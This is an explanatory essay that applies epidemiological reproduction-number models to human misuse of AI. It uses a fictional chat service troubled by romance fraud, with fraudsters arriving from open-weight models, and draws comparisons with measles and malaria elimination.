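# Whether AI misuse persists below a platform's spread threshold when open-weight releases reseed it

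## The spread threshold and what counts as a case of AI misuse

In epidemiology, the reproduction number of an infection is the average number of new infections that one infected person causes. When that number is below 1, the infection cannot sustain itself in a population, but it can persist as long as infected people keep arriving from elsewhere. Harmful uses of artificial intelligence (AI) also spread between people, as when one fraudster shows another how to make a chatbot write to victims, or sells a tool that does it. Some harmful uses reach a company's service from outside, because anyone can download certain AI models and learn a misuse on them without dealing with the company. The result from epidemiology may therefore bear on how much one AI company can achieve by policing its own service.

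Ostrel is a fictional company that sells access to a chat model. Some customers use the model for romance fraud. They pose as a lover online, have the model write the messages, and eventually ask the victim for money. They also teach the method to others. Ostrel starts closing accounts that circulate scam scripts, which halves the rate at which fraudsters on the platform recruit others. But people who learned the method on a downloaded model keep signing up with Ostrel because its model writes more persuasively. Will romance fraud on Ostrel die out?

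### Why the threshold is 1

Without new arrivals, spread depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of others each fraudster brings in before giving up. If R is 2, a first generation of 100 fraudsters leads to a second of 200, a third of 400 and an eleventh of 102,400. If R is 0.5, it takes two fraudsters to bring in one, so the generations shrink from 100 to 50 to 25 and so on, for a total of about 200 people, including the first 100. The threshold is 1 because at that value each generation exactly replaces itself.

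These are averages, and real chains depend on luck. *Branching Processes* (Jacob, 2010) sets out the standard mathematics. In the simplest model, every case produces a random number of new cases, independently of the others and with the same odds. If the average, R, is 1 or less, the chain always dies out. Below 1, the expected size of the whole chain is the starting number divided by (1 − R), which is where the 200 comes from. If the number of recruits per fraudster also follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events, then at R = 0.5 about 61 per cent of chains that begin with a single fraudster never recruit anyone else. Under the same model, about one in five of these single-fraudster chains dies out even at R = 2.

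Whether halving R is enough depends on where it started. If R was 3, halving it gives 1.5, and the fraud still grows. If R was 2, halving it gives exactly 1, the borderline case. There, a calculation using only averages predicts a steady number of fraudsters forever, while the model that includes chance predicts that the fraud eventually dies out, possibly after a very long time. Suppose Ostrel began at 2 and a second round of measures halves R again, to 0.5. All these values are illustrative.

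Epidemiologists have separate names for the number before and after such measures. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, a study of COVID-19 in New York City, uses "basic reproduction number" for the average in a wholly susceptible population without disease control, and "control reproduction number" for the average with control in place. Measles has a basic number of 12 to 18, according to Michaud (2026) in *Measles Elimination Status*, an explainer from the health policy organisation KFF. According to Pellis, Ball and Trapman (2012) in *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures*, a perfect vaccine must protect a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of people to bring the number down to 1, where R₀ is the basic number. For measles that is 92 to 94 per cent, close to the 95 per cent coverage that vaccination campaigns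 commonly aim for. Ostrel's basic number is 2 and its control number is 0.5. From here on, R means the control number, since that is the one a company can change.

### Choosing what to count

A reproduction number counts cases, and it is not obvious what a case of AI misuse is. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetence but does not settle the unit. The following definitions do:

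- A misuse case is one actor who uses a given harmful AI capability on a given platform during a given period. The actor can be a person or a group that works as one.
- A platform is a service through which one provider offers AI models and on which it can watch, limit or ban users.
- Onward transfer occurs when a misuse case leads another actor to begin the same misuse, by sharing know-how, access or a finished tool.
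- A seed is a case on the platform whose cause lies outside it, like a traveller who arrives with measles.

A gang of five who run one scam together count as one case on Ostrel. A fraudster who continues from March into April adds to April's caseload but not to R, because nobody newly brought that person in. If an Ostrel customer teaches the method to a friend who uses it on a rival service, the total number of fraudsters rises by one, but Ostrel's R does not rise.

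Counting cases in other units can give quite different answers. For example, two fraudsters might be active on Ostrel in March, and one might train a newcomer before both stop. The newcomer works harder than either of them and opens more accounts because Ostrel now closes them faster.

| What Ostrel counts | March | April | April divided by March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accounts | 4 | 12 | 3 |
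| Prompts | 1,000 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Messages to victims | 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 |

The number of fraudsters has halved, but a dashboard that tracked accounts or messages would show an epidemic because the fraudsters are busier. The number of messages may well matter more to the victims, but Ostrel can tell whether its customers are still recruiting new fraudsters only by counting actors.

Epidemiologists faced a similar choice between counting people and counting households. Fraser (2007), in *Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic*, argues for counting households when countermeasures such as quarantine apply to whole households. He also mentions that researchers counted farms in the British foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001. The individual and household reproduction numbers usually differ, but Pellis and colleagues explain that they cross 1 together, so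 either can show whether an outbreak will grow.

That reassurance does not apply to accounts. The number of people in a household limits an outbreak inside it, but nothing similar limits how many accounts one determined fraudster can open. The reproduction number for accounts can therefore be well above 1 while the reproduction number for actors is below 1.

The companies' own reports show that accounts do not always correspond one-to-one with the actors using them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts in Cambodia that all served one fake dating agency targeting young men in Indonesia. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units associated with Iranian security agencies. The same report covers extortionists who used a victim's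 account, having stolen a company's access key to an AI service and run attacks with it for about three weeks.

Counting accounts can also understate the number of cases. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) reported a bot on the messaging service Telegram that its operators marketed for romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and offered several AI models, with Claude advertised as the one with high emotional intelligence. Users didn't need their own Claude accounts, so a provider that counted accounts might see a single customer. By the definitions above, every user who ran scams through Claude was a separate case, and the operators had caused many of these cases by sharing access. The true number is unknown, because some of the 10,000 may not have used Claude or defrauded anyone. R is an average, so it can hide operators like these. If one toolmaker equips 1,000 newcomers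 and 1,999 other fraudsters recruit nobody, R is 0.5.

### Where seeds come from

Seeds can come from rival services, criminal forums or open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send in requests, as Ostrel does. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

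The release of an open-weight model cannot be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that hosting websites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but that a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. The developer cannot force a correction on those copies. It also cannot monitor their use, because they run on users' own or rented computers and the requests never pass through its systems. Users can retrain the model to undo its safety training, or delete the code that blocks harmful requests.

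Counting copies would be as misleading as counting accounts. A thousand downloads may include no fraudster, and one copy behind a Telegram bot could serve thousands. Someone who learns romance fraud on a downloaded model is not a case on Ostrel unless they move there and use its model for the same purpose, at which point they become a seed. Such mixing of tools does happen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work.

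A ban can do little about a system that already runs elsewhere, as one of Anthropic's cases shows. A customer, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished platform ran on the agency's premises with a local language model. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work but did not stop the platform.

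### Self-sustaining or merely present

At R = 0.5, Ostrel's managers can say that romance fraud does not sustain itself on their service, because R is below 1 and every chain of recruitment eventually ends. They could easily confuse this with the claim that the service has no romance fraud, which is false as long as fraudsters keep arriving from outside. The number of fraudsters present at any time depends on both the rate of arrival and R.

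Public health officials have long had to distinguish these claims. The United States counted measles as "eliminated" from 2000 until 2026, but had cases throughout. Michaud explains that elimination means continuous transmission within the country has been interrupted for at least 12 months, with surveillance good enough to detect it had it continued. Between 2001 and 2011 the country had 64 outbreaks, with a median size of six cases. About 40 per cent of all cases came from abroad, and most of those infected nobody else.

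The measles elimination status ended in November 2026. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that a commission of the Pan American Health Organization found that the same genotype and lineage of the virus had circulated without a break for 12 months or more. The outbreaks could have formed one long chain that began in Texas in January 2025, or they could have come from separate importations. The number of cases, though large, could not show which by itself, but genetic sequencing of the virus helps to tell the two apart. Ostrel has a harder job because scam messages carry no such lineage. If it finds 50 fraudsters on its service in every month of the year, it can't tell from their messages whether they are recruiting one another or are all new arrivals who recruit nobody.

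### Earlier accounts of AI misuse

Earlier work on AI misuse mostly divided it into stages. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) used the example of voice cloning to distinguish awareness, deployment and sustained use. A scammer must first learn that cloned voices exist and believe they would help, and then needs the skill or the software to use them. Sustained use depends on the return, so scammers will drop the method if banks catch the calls quickly. Ovadya and Whittlestone also described an "access ratchet", in which a technology becomes much harder to deal with once it is easy to misuse and has proved profitable.

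Four years later, Anderljung and Hazell proposed a "Misuse Chain" in which an actor acquires the capabilities, carries out the misuse and causes harm, and society responds. They meant it to sort countermeasures by when they act, from limits on who may use a model, through measures that keep harmful content from reaching people, to penalties for the perpetrator.

Both accounts trace a misuse from possibility to damage. Neither covers how many further misusers each misuse creates, so neither contains a threshold. "Sustained use" in the 2019 paper concerns whether malicious actors find a method worth continuing, which they could do for years without recruiting anyone. Still, the stages show where passing a method on would have an effect. A fraudster who shares a script makes others aware of the method, and one who sells a working bot removes most of the difficulty of deployment.

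Later work estimated some of these quantities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor per year as separate factors, just as cases are distinguished from outputs on Ostrel. In a workshop on ransomware, some experts doubted that AI would add many actors, because the hardest barrier was getting into a criminal group's affiliate programme, and one group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers might work without a group and start from old ransomware code that was already public, which would make them more like seeds than recruits.

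The proposed comparison with disease has not been tested. The theorem about R = 1 is certain for chains that meet its assumptions, but nobody has shown that AI misuse meets them, and there appears to be no published reproduction number for human misuse of AI. The closest work is *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network on which every user is an AI agent. They tracked which agents mentioned capabilities such as trading or software exploits, and estimated reproduction numbers from 1.26 to 3.53. These estimates measure the spread of mentions rather than misuse, and the choice of unit again affects the result. With all 46,872 agents in the denominator, instead of the 18,350 that had mentioned at least one capability, the range falls to 1.09 to 1.39. Their formula is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of agents that mentioned the capability.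 As Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge, it gives a result above 1 whenever any agent has mentioned the capability, so it could not have detected a capability that was spreading below the threshold.

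## How cases persist below the threshold when new ones arrive from outside

When R is below 1 and seeds arrive at a steady rate, the number of fraudsters on Ostrel settles at a level determined by R and that rate.

### From one seed to a steady level

Suppose Ostrel's measures work slightly less well than planned and leave R at 0.6 instead of 0.5. One seed then recruits 0.6 others on average. Those recruit 0.6 times as many again, which is 0.36, and the generation after that has 0.216. In general, one seed causes R cases, then R², then R³ and so on. Call the total, including the seed, T:

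T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

Multiplying T by R gives the same series without the 1 at the front. So T − RT = 1, and T = 1/(1 − R). Subtracting the seed leaves R/(1 − R) cases. At R = 0.6, each seed leads to 1.5 further cases on average.

If s seeds arrive each month, the number of new cases a month settles at s/(1 − R). With R = 0.6 and 20 seeds a month, Ostrel has 20/0.4 = 50 new cases a month. The level stays at 50 because those 50 fraudsters recruit 30 others on the service, and another 20 arrive from outside.

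The number of new cases takes time to reach 50 a month. If Ostrel starts with no fraudsters and a generation takes one month, the first month has 20 new cases. The second has 32, made up of 20 more seeds and 12 recruits. The third has 39 and the fourth 44, and by the eighth month the number is within one of 50. If the service instead had 1,000 new cases in the month before the measures took effect, the following months would have 620, 392 and 255, falling towards 50. If recruiting someone took three months instead of one, the level would still be 50, but Ostrel would approach it a third as fast.

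These figures are for new cases. If fraudsters stay active for two months on average, 50 new cases a month means about 100 are active at any one time.

The table shows how the result changes with R when 20 seeds arrive each month. For the last column, seeding stops after the level has settled, and a generation takes one month.

| R | Further cases per seed | New cases a month | Share of cases that are seeds | Months without seeding until there is less than one new case a month |
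|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 29 | 70% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 50 | 40% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 200 | 10% | 51 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 400 | 5% | 117 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2,000 | 1% | 757 |

At R = 1 the number of new cases never levels off, because it rises by 20 each month. Above 1 it grows exponentially, and the seeds soon make little difference.

### When the arrivals stop

Suppose people stop arriving from outside. At R = 0.6, the 50 fraudsters of the last month recruit 30 others on average, who recruit 18, and the later months have about 11, 6, 4 and 2. An average of 75 more people take up the fraud before it ends. If the number of recruits per fraudster follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that nobody new takes up the fraud is about 62 per cent in the eighth month and 94 per cent by the twelfth.

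Cases can persist without sustained spread. Ostrel had 50 new cases every month, possibly for years, but this was not sustained spread because it would have ended within about a year of the last arrival from outside.

Near the threshold, the difference is hard to see. At R = 0.95, Ostrel would still have about 117 new cases a month two years after the last seed, and a further 7,600 people would take up the fraud before it died out. A manager who watched this for two years might well conclude that R was above 1.

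### A name for the state in between

Malaria officials have long argued about what to call a country where the disease can't sustain itself but keeps arriving. In *How absolute is zero?*, Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010) reviewed decades of these arguments and used the same series to clarify them. Imported cases are the seeds, and R/(1 − R) is the ratio of locally acquired cases to imported ones. The ratio is one to three at R = 0.25, one to one at 0.5 and nine to one at 0.9. A country with an R of 0.25 that imported 1,000 cases a year could expect more than 300 local cases a year, even though it had interrupted endemic transmission.

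Many definitions of elimination require zero locally acquired cases, so such a country would fail them. Cohen and colleagues argue that zero is practically impossible wherever malaria keeps arriving. Even at R = 0.25, each imported case has more than a 20 per cent chance of infecting at least one other person. The United States, which has about 1,200 imported cases a year by their figures, had 63 domestic outbreaks between 1957 and 2003, with 156 locally acquired cases. To keep the chance of three or more local cases in a year below 25 per cent, the country would need an R of about 0.04.

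They proposed three states instead:

- In "controlled low-endemic malaria", the disease is no longer a major burden, but transmission would continue without any imports.
- In "controlled non-endemic malaria", endemic transmission has ended, but there are so many imports that some local transmission is inevitable. Elimination would follow if the imports stopped causing cases.
- In "elimination", onward transmission from imports is so low that the risk of the disease re-establishing itself is minimal, and the country has the capacity and commitment to keep it that way.

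Ostrel is in the second state, so cutting off arrivals would end the fraud there. It would change nothing on a service with the same 50 new cases a month but no arrivals and an R of 1.

The global malaria eradication programme of the 1950s and 1960s also classified cases by origin. A case caught directly from an imported one was "introduced", and a case from any later generation was "indigenous". The programme aimed to bring indigenous cases to zero and accepted that introduced ones would continue. By that classification, 20 of Ostrel's 50 monthly cases are imported, 12 are introduced and 18 are indigenous.

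In countries that have eliminated malaria, its R is far below the threshold. *A sticky situation* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reports 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 local ones in 30 such countries. The yearly estimates of R average about 0.04, but about 85 per cent of them are below 0.01, and a few large outbreaks account for much of the average. The true values may be lower still, because countries probably miss more than half of their imported cases but are less likely to miss a chain of local ones. With an R of 0.04, Ostrel would have 21 new cases a month, nearly all of them arrivals.

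Elimination was also surprisingly durable. Of the 50 countries that succeeded, only four later had a resurgence, compared with 36 of the 49 that tried and failed. Sri Lanka, which came close, got down to six locally acquired cases but had more than 500,000 six years later. Having few cases therefore gave little protection where the disease could still sustain itself, while countries with a very low R could receive imported cases for decades without a resurgence.

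### A few arrivals and a large caseload

Close to the threshold, a small flow of arrivals can maintain a large number of cases. Engen, Tian and colleagues (2021) worked this out for COVID-19 in *The ecological dynamics of the coronavirus epidemics during transmission from outside sources*. They adapted a model that ecologists use for animal populations divided by age, replacing age with time since infection and births with new infections. In the adapted model, R is the sum of the daily rates of infection.

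In one example, R is 0.96 and an average of ten infected people enter a country each day. The number of infectious people fluctuates around a mean of about 3,516. Dividing daily arrivals by 1 − R gives 10/0.04 = 250 new infections a day, which matches that mean if each person counts as infectious for about two weeks.

The size of the fluctuations depends on how evenly people transmit the virus and whether infected travellers arrive separately or in groups. If infections and arrivals happen independently and at random, the standard deviation is 267, so the number of cases mostly stays between about 3,000 and 4,050. But people often infect several members of a family or several guests at a party, and infected travellers may come in groups. If this makes the variance four times as large, the standard deviation doubles to 533 and the mean doesn't change.

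The fluctuations are also slow. Engen and colleagues measure how long a deviation from the mean takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. This takes 42 days at R = 0.85, 131 days at 0.95 and 662 days at 0.99. A country near the threshold can therefore have more or fewer cases than usual for many months, even if R and the number of arrivals stay the same.

If arrivals stopped, the virus would certainly die out in this model, because R is below 1. But their formula gives a median time to extinction of about two and a half years for an outbreak that starts with 3,516 infectious people at R = 0.96. Uneven transmission would shorten this time on average, because most chains end quickly when a few people cause most of the infections.

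### Outbreaks of different sizes

The same kinds of fluctuation would occur on Ostrel. If seeds and recruits both follow Poisson distributions, the monthly number of new cases has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 9. A month with 35 or 65 cases would not be unusual, and Ostrel's managers would be wrong to credit or blame their latest measures for it.

The chains that make up the total vary widely in size. At R = 0.6, about 55 per cent of seeds recruit nobody, but 3.5 per cent start a chain that reaches ten fraudsters or more. Ostrel receives 240 seeds a year, so it should expect about eight such chains annually. Anyone who investigated only those eight would see fraud passing through one generation after another and might think it was out of control.

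Recruiting is probably less even than a Poisson distribution assumes, since one toolmaker can equip hundreds of others. Epidemiologists often use a negative binomial distribution instead, which has a second parameter for how unequally cases recruit. If that parameter is 0.2, which means recruiting is very unequal, and R is still 0.6, about 76 per cent of seeds recruit nobody. The average chain still contains 2.5 cases, so the remaining chains must be larger on average than under a Poisson distribution.

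The seeding rate determines whether anyone notices the gaps between chains. With 20 seeds a month, virtually every month would have a new case. With one seed every six months, about 72 per cent of months would have no new case, and the fraud would appear as separate outbreaks. R is 0.6 in both cases, so neither is sustained spread.

### Measles after elimination

Measles in countries that have eliminated it follows this pattern of separate outbreaks. De Serres, Gay and Farrington set out the theory in *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination* (2000). When R is below 1, outbreak sizes follow a predictable distribution, with many single cases and a few long chains, so a large outbreak doesn't by itself mean that elimination has failed.

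Measles records are unusually good. *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* explains that state and local health departments investigate the reported cases and link them into clusters. Researchers estimated an R of 0.52 for the United States from 2001 to 2011. With that value, the formula gives about 1.1 further cases for each imported one.

A large outbreak in California in 2015 made it possible to check whether this had changed. It began with substantial transmission in the Disney theme parks. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* describes how 40 cases led to 91 more over several generations. The study's main estimate of R was 0.69, higher than 0.52, but the difference was not statistically significant. At R = 0.69, the formula predicts 89 further cases from 40. That is close to 91, but it isn't independent confirmation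 because the estimate comes from the same outbreak.

When the researchers allowed R to be higher for the first generation outside the parks, the estimate could have been above 1, but the margin of error was wide and they could not always tell which generation a case belonged to. A chain that begins above the threshold can still die out if later cases transmit less.

Iran had more frequent outbreaks. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* counts 153 from 2014 to 2016, about one a week, and still concludes that the country had achieved elimination by the end of 2015. The study estimated R as 0.79 from the proportion of imported cases, 0.83 from the sizes of outbreaks and 0.76 from the number of generations in each. The highest upper confidence limit was 0.97, still below 1. With R at 0.79, each imported case would lead to nearly four others on average.

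Countries can also lose elimination status. In 2016, the Americas became the first World Health Organization region to eliminate measles. Xinhua reports that the region regained that status in 2024, after Venezuela and Brazil had interrupted endemic transmission. It lost the status again in November 2025. By then, measles had circulated in Canada for at least 12 months, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2025). Mexico, Bolivia and the United States lost their national status a year later. The United States had more than 7,000 cases and 11 deaths in two years, according to Global News' *U.S., Mexico both lose their measles elimination statuses*.

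Twelve months of unbroken circulation is strong evidence of sustained spread when the alternative is an R well below 1. Measles takes around 12 days to pass from one person to the next, so a year covers about 30 generations. The chance that a single chain lasts that long is less than one in a hundred million at R = 0.52, but about one in 40 at R = 0.95. A country that was just below the threshold and imported measles dozens of times a year could therefore meet the twelve-month criterion by chance, although its outbreaks would eventually end without new imports.

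### Persistence without arrivals

In all these examples, cases persist below the threshold because new ones keep arriving. But in some malaria models, an infection can persist indefinitely with a reproduction number below 1 even without arrivals.

Suppose R₀, the average number of people one case infects in a population without immunity, is 0.8. Malaria brought into such a population by a few imported cases would soon die out. Where malaria is already common, many people have partial immunity. They may have no symptoms and therefore take no medicine, which leaves them infectious for longer. If they infect enough additional people to bring the average up to 1, malaria continues. The same place then has two stable states (a bistable equilibrium), one without malaria and one with a lot of it, and its history determines which one it is in.

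This would be bad news for policy, because reducing R₀ below 1 would no longer guarantee elimination. Griffin (2016), in *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria elimination?*, tested whether this was likely for the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* in Africa. He took two existing models fitted to detailed data on infection and disease at different ages, and calculated the R₀ that would produce each steady level of infection. If any stable level had an R₀ below 1, malaria could persist below the threshold in that model.

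With the best-fitting parameter values, neither model allowed it. In the first model, some less likely values did, but mainly when nearly everyone with symptoms received effective treatment. The probability was 1 per cent if 90 per cent of symptomatic cases received such treatment, 4 per cent if 95 per cent did and 13 per cent if all did. None of the 14 versions of the second model allowed it, although Griffin had no comparable measure of uncertainty for that model.

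This is because immunity also lowers the number of parasites in the blood, which makes a person less likely to infect a mosquito. When researchers let mosquitoes feed on people in areas of high transmission, young children were generally the most infectious, even though they were also the most likely to become ill and receive treatment. The earlier models that suggested a second stable state had not used such data. Griffin concludes that keeping R₀ below 1 for long enough will eliminate malaria locally "unless there is re-importation".

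This also affects how we explain why malaria elimination has been so durable. One possible explanation was that malaria had two stable states, so it could persist in a country with an R₀ below 1 but would not return once a campaign had eliminated it. If malaria doesn't behave like that, other explanations become more likely. Smith and colleagues discuss several, including better housing, urbanisation and health services that find and treat cases quickly.

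AI misuse could have two stable states if recruiting became easier as fraudsters became more common. In an invented example, each fraudster on Ostrel recruits 0.6 others as long as there are fewer than 300 new cases a month. Above 300, there are enough customers for people to make a living selling ready-made scam bots, and each fraudster recruits 1.2 others until the supply of willing people runs out at 1,000 a month. With 20 seeds a month, Ostrel would normally stay at 50 new cases a month. But if a sudden influx brought it to 320, the following months would have 404, 505 and 626 new cases, and the number would climb to 1,000. Even if all arrivals then stopped, the fraud would not die out unless Ostrel pushed the number below 300. No study appears to have looked for this effect in AI misuse.

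### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula s/(1 − R) assumes that R is constant. If R instead varied randomly from month to month, at 0.3 in half of the months and 0.9 in the other half, the average would still be 50 new cases a month, but the standard deviation would rise from about 9 to about 22. A long stretch above the threshold would have a larger effect. If Ostrel's controls lapsed and R stayed at 1.2 for six months, new cases would grow from 50 a month to about 348.

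Seeds and recruits must also be equally good at recruiting. People who arrive from elsewhere may be more experienced than those they teach. If each seed recruits 1.2 others, while everyone recruited on Ostrel still recruits 0.6, each seed leads to 1.2/0.4 = 3 further cases instead of 1.5, and Ostrel has 80 new cases a month. Seeds can also spread less than the cases they lead to. A traveller with COVID-19 who has already been infectious for several days has less time left to infect people in the new country, and Engen and colleagues correct for this.

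Another assumption is that seeds arrive steadily and independently of each other. A new open-weight model or a popular tutorial could instead bring 200 people in one month. The 180 extra seeds would lead to 450 extra cases, counting the seeds themselves, with about 350 in the first three months. The number of cases would then drift back to 50. If members of the same criminal forum tend to arrive together, the long-run average stays the same but the fluctuations become larger, as they do when infected travellers arrive in groups.

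The formula also assumes no shortage of people to recruit, which matters most near the threshold. Suppose that only 2,000 people would ever consider romance fraud, that a case lasts one month, and that fraudsters waste some of their recruiting effort on people who are already doing it. At R = 0.6, Ostrel would have about 48 new cases a month instead of the 50 the formula gives. At R = 0.95, it would have about 159 instead of 400.

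Finally, the number of seeds must not depend on what happens on Ostrel. This assumption would fail if Ostrel's fraudsters taught the method to people on other services and some of those people later signed up with Ostrel. They would count as arrivals from outside, although the chain that produced them started on Ostrel.

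## Whether to apply the threshold to one platform or to the whole system

Once Ostrel's own fraudsters help produce its arrivals, whether misuse is above or below the threshold depends on where the platform's boundary lies.

### Where the outside begins

Epidemiologists have argued over where to draw this boundary for diseases that infect several species. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (2002) defines a reservoir as one or more connected populations in which a pathogen can persist permanently and from which it reaches a "target population", the one the investigator wants to protect. Spotted hyenas in the Serengeti appear to maintain their own strain of rabies, but by this definition they are not a reservoir unless that strain causes disease in another species.

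Under the test proposed in the same paper, a reservoir exists if an infection keeps appearing in the target population but would die out there once all transmission from other populations stopped. The paper's definition also allows two populations that could not maintain an infection separately to form a reservoir together by passing it back and forth, and the target population can itself be part of the reservoir.

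Ashford (2003), in *When Is a Reservoir Not a Reservoir?*, preferred to define a reservoir as the whole ecological system in which the pathogen survives indefinitely, without reference to a target. *Disease reservoirs* keeps the target but acknowledges that the target is a matter of definition and may not match the ecology. For romance fraud, Ostrel's managers would naturally choose their own service as the target. A government that wants fewer victims has little reason to care which service a fraudster uses, so Ashford's definition suits it better.

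Some models include nothing outside the platform. *Platform-Driven Hate Speech* (Solferino, 2026), for example, describes a single monopolist platform with a fixed population. In this model, a tax on algorithmic amplification reduces hate speech, and nobody can arrive from another service to replace the people who stop.

With AI misuse, the release of an open-weight model does seem independent of the platform, since developers don't publish models because of fraudsters on Ostrel. But the later use of that model for fraud may not be independent, because some of the people using it may have learned the method from an Ostrel customer.

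### Two places in one matrix

The standard tool for connected populations is a table called the next-generation matrix. *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2009) defines each entry as the expected number of new cases in one category caused by one newly infected individual in another. The categories can be ages, species or, as here, two places.

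Suppose Ostrel has brought its R down to 0.5 as planned. In this invented example, the matrix is:

| | Caused by one case on Ostrel | Caused by one case outside |
|---|---|---|
| New cases on Ostrel | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| New cases outside | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Ostrel (0.5) and the outside (0.9) are both below the threshold, so the fraud would die out in both if nobody crossed between them. Suppose people do cross, and that there are 100 fraudsters on Ostrel and none outside at first. They recruit 50 others on Ostrel and 30 outside. Those 80 then recruit 34 on Ostrel (half of 50, plus 0.3 times 30) and 42 outside (0.3 times 50, plus 0.9 times 30).

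| Generation | New cases on Ostrel | New cases outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 2 | 34 | 42 | 76 |
| 3 | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| 4 | 29 | 52 | 81 |
| 5 | 30 | 56 | 86 |
| 10 | 40 | 75 | 115 |

The total falls for two generations and then starts to rise, eventually by about 6 per cent a generation. Ostrel's own count falls for four generations before rising, so for some months its managers would have good reason to think their measures had worked.

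The long-run growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix multiplies some particular mix of cases without changing the proportions. For a matrix with two rows and two columns, Diekmann and colleagues give a formula that needs only two quantities. The trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. The determinant is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36. The largest eigenvalue is then

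½ × (1.4 + √(1.4² − 4 × 0.36)) ≈ 1.06.

The system-wide reproduction number is above 1 because 0.5 and 0.9 leave out everyone who takes up the fraud in the other place. Across both places, a fraudster on Ostrel recruits an average of 0.8 others and a fraudster outside recruits 1.2. In the long run, about 35 per cent of new cases are on Ostrel and 65 per cent outside, which gives a weighted average of 1.06.

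The effect is well established in mathematics. In *Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks*, Saumell-Mendiola, Serrano and Boguñá (2012) proved that when two networks are linked, the largest eigenvalue of the pair is always larger than that of either network alone. Two networks well below their own thresholds could therefore sustain an epidemic together, even with few links between them. They checked this by simulating two networks of a million people each.

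Even with the same two networks and the same number of links between them, the infection could die out or persist depending on who held the links. Fewer links were enough for it to persist if the best-connected people in each network also had most of the contacts in the other. The equivalent for Ostrel would be a toolmaker with many customers on Ostrel and many elsewhere, who could connect Ostrel to other services better than dozens of ordinary fraudsters who each know one person on another service.

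In that model, an infection that persists in one network persists in both. But *Epidemics on Interconnected Networks* (2012) describes a "mixed phase", in which the disease is active in only one of the networks. People who recover can catch the disease again in the first model, but in the second each person has it at most once. Fraudsters can give up and start again, so the first model seems closer to their case.

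### Newcomers and people who move

Ostrel's matrix counts only people who are new to the fraud. Someone who moves from a downloaded model to Ostrel is a seed for Ostrel but doesn't add to the number of fraudsters in the whole system. If the matrix counted every move as a new case, without recording that the old case had ended, a few fraudsters who kept switching services could push the system-wide number above 1 without recruiting anybody.

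Careful bookkeeping avoids this, but it doesn't produce a unique number. *The Failure of R₀* shows this by adding the same amount to an infection's rate of new cases and its rate of removal, which changes the calculated reproduction number but not the course of the epidemic. For example, if cases arise at a rate of 0.5 and end at a rate of 1, the reproduction number is 0.5. Adding 5 to both rates gives 5.5/6, or about 0.92. Both numbers are below 1, because adding the same amount to both rates can't move the reproduction number across that threshold. A system-wide number is therefore more reliable for telling whether misuse is growing than for measuring how far it is from the threshold.

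### What Ostrel can change by itself

Ostrel's recruiting on its own service is 0.5, already below the threshold. If Ostrel reduces it by 80 per cent, to 0.1, the trace becomes 1.0 and the determinant becomes zero, so the system-wide number is exactly 1.

Each fraud case on Ostrel directly causes an average of 0.5 further cases there. It also causes 0.3 cases outside, each of which starts a chain averaging 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 outside cases, counting the first. The resulting 0.3 × 10 = 3 outside cases each cause 0.3 new cases on Ostrel, or 0.9 in total. Each case on Ostrel therefore leads to 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 others there. Ostrel would record the 0.9 that arise through outside cases, nearly two thirds of the total, as seeds.

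Epidemiologists call 1.4 Ostrel's type reproduction number, T. *Structure of epidemic models* (Kuniya, 2021) explains that an intervention on one group can stop an epidemic if it prevents more than a fraction 1 − 1/T of the new cases in that group. For Ostrel, that is 29 per cent of all new cases on the service, including those that come from outside. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (Van den Driessche, 2017) describes a more general "target reproduction number" for interventions that affect only some entries of the matrix. For recruiting within Ostrel alone, this number is 5, which gives the 80 per cent (1 − 1/5).

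The same method shows how much each possible change would have to achieve to bring the system down to 1:

| What changes | From | To | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting within Ostrel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Transfer in one direction between Ostrel and the outside | 0.3 | 0.17 | 44% |
| All recruiting by fraudsters on Ostrel, wherever the recruits go | 0.8 | 0.57 | 29% |
| Recruiting within the outside | 0.9 | 0.82 | 9% |

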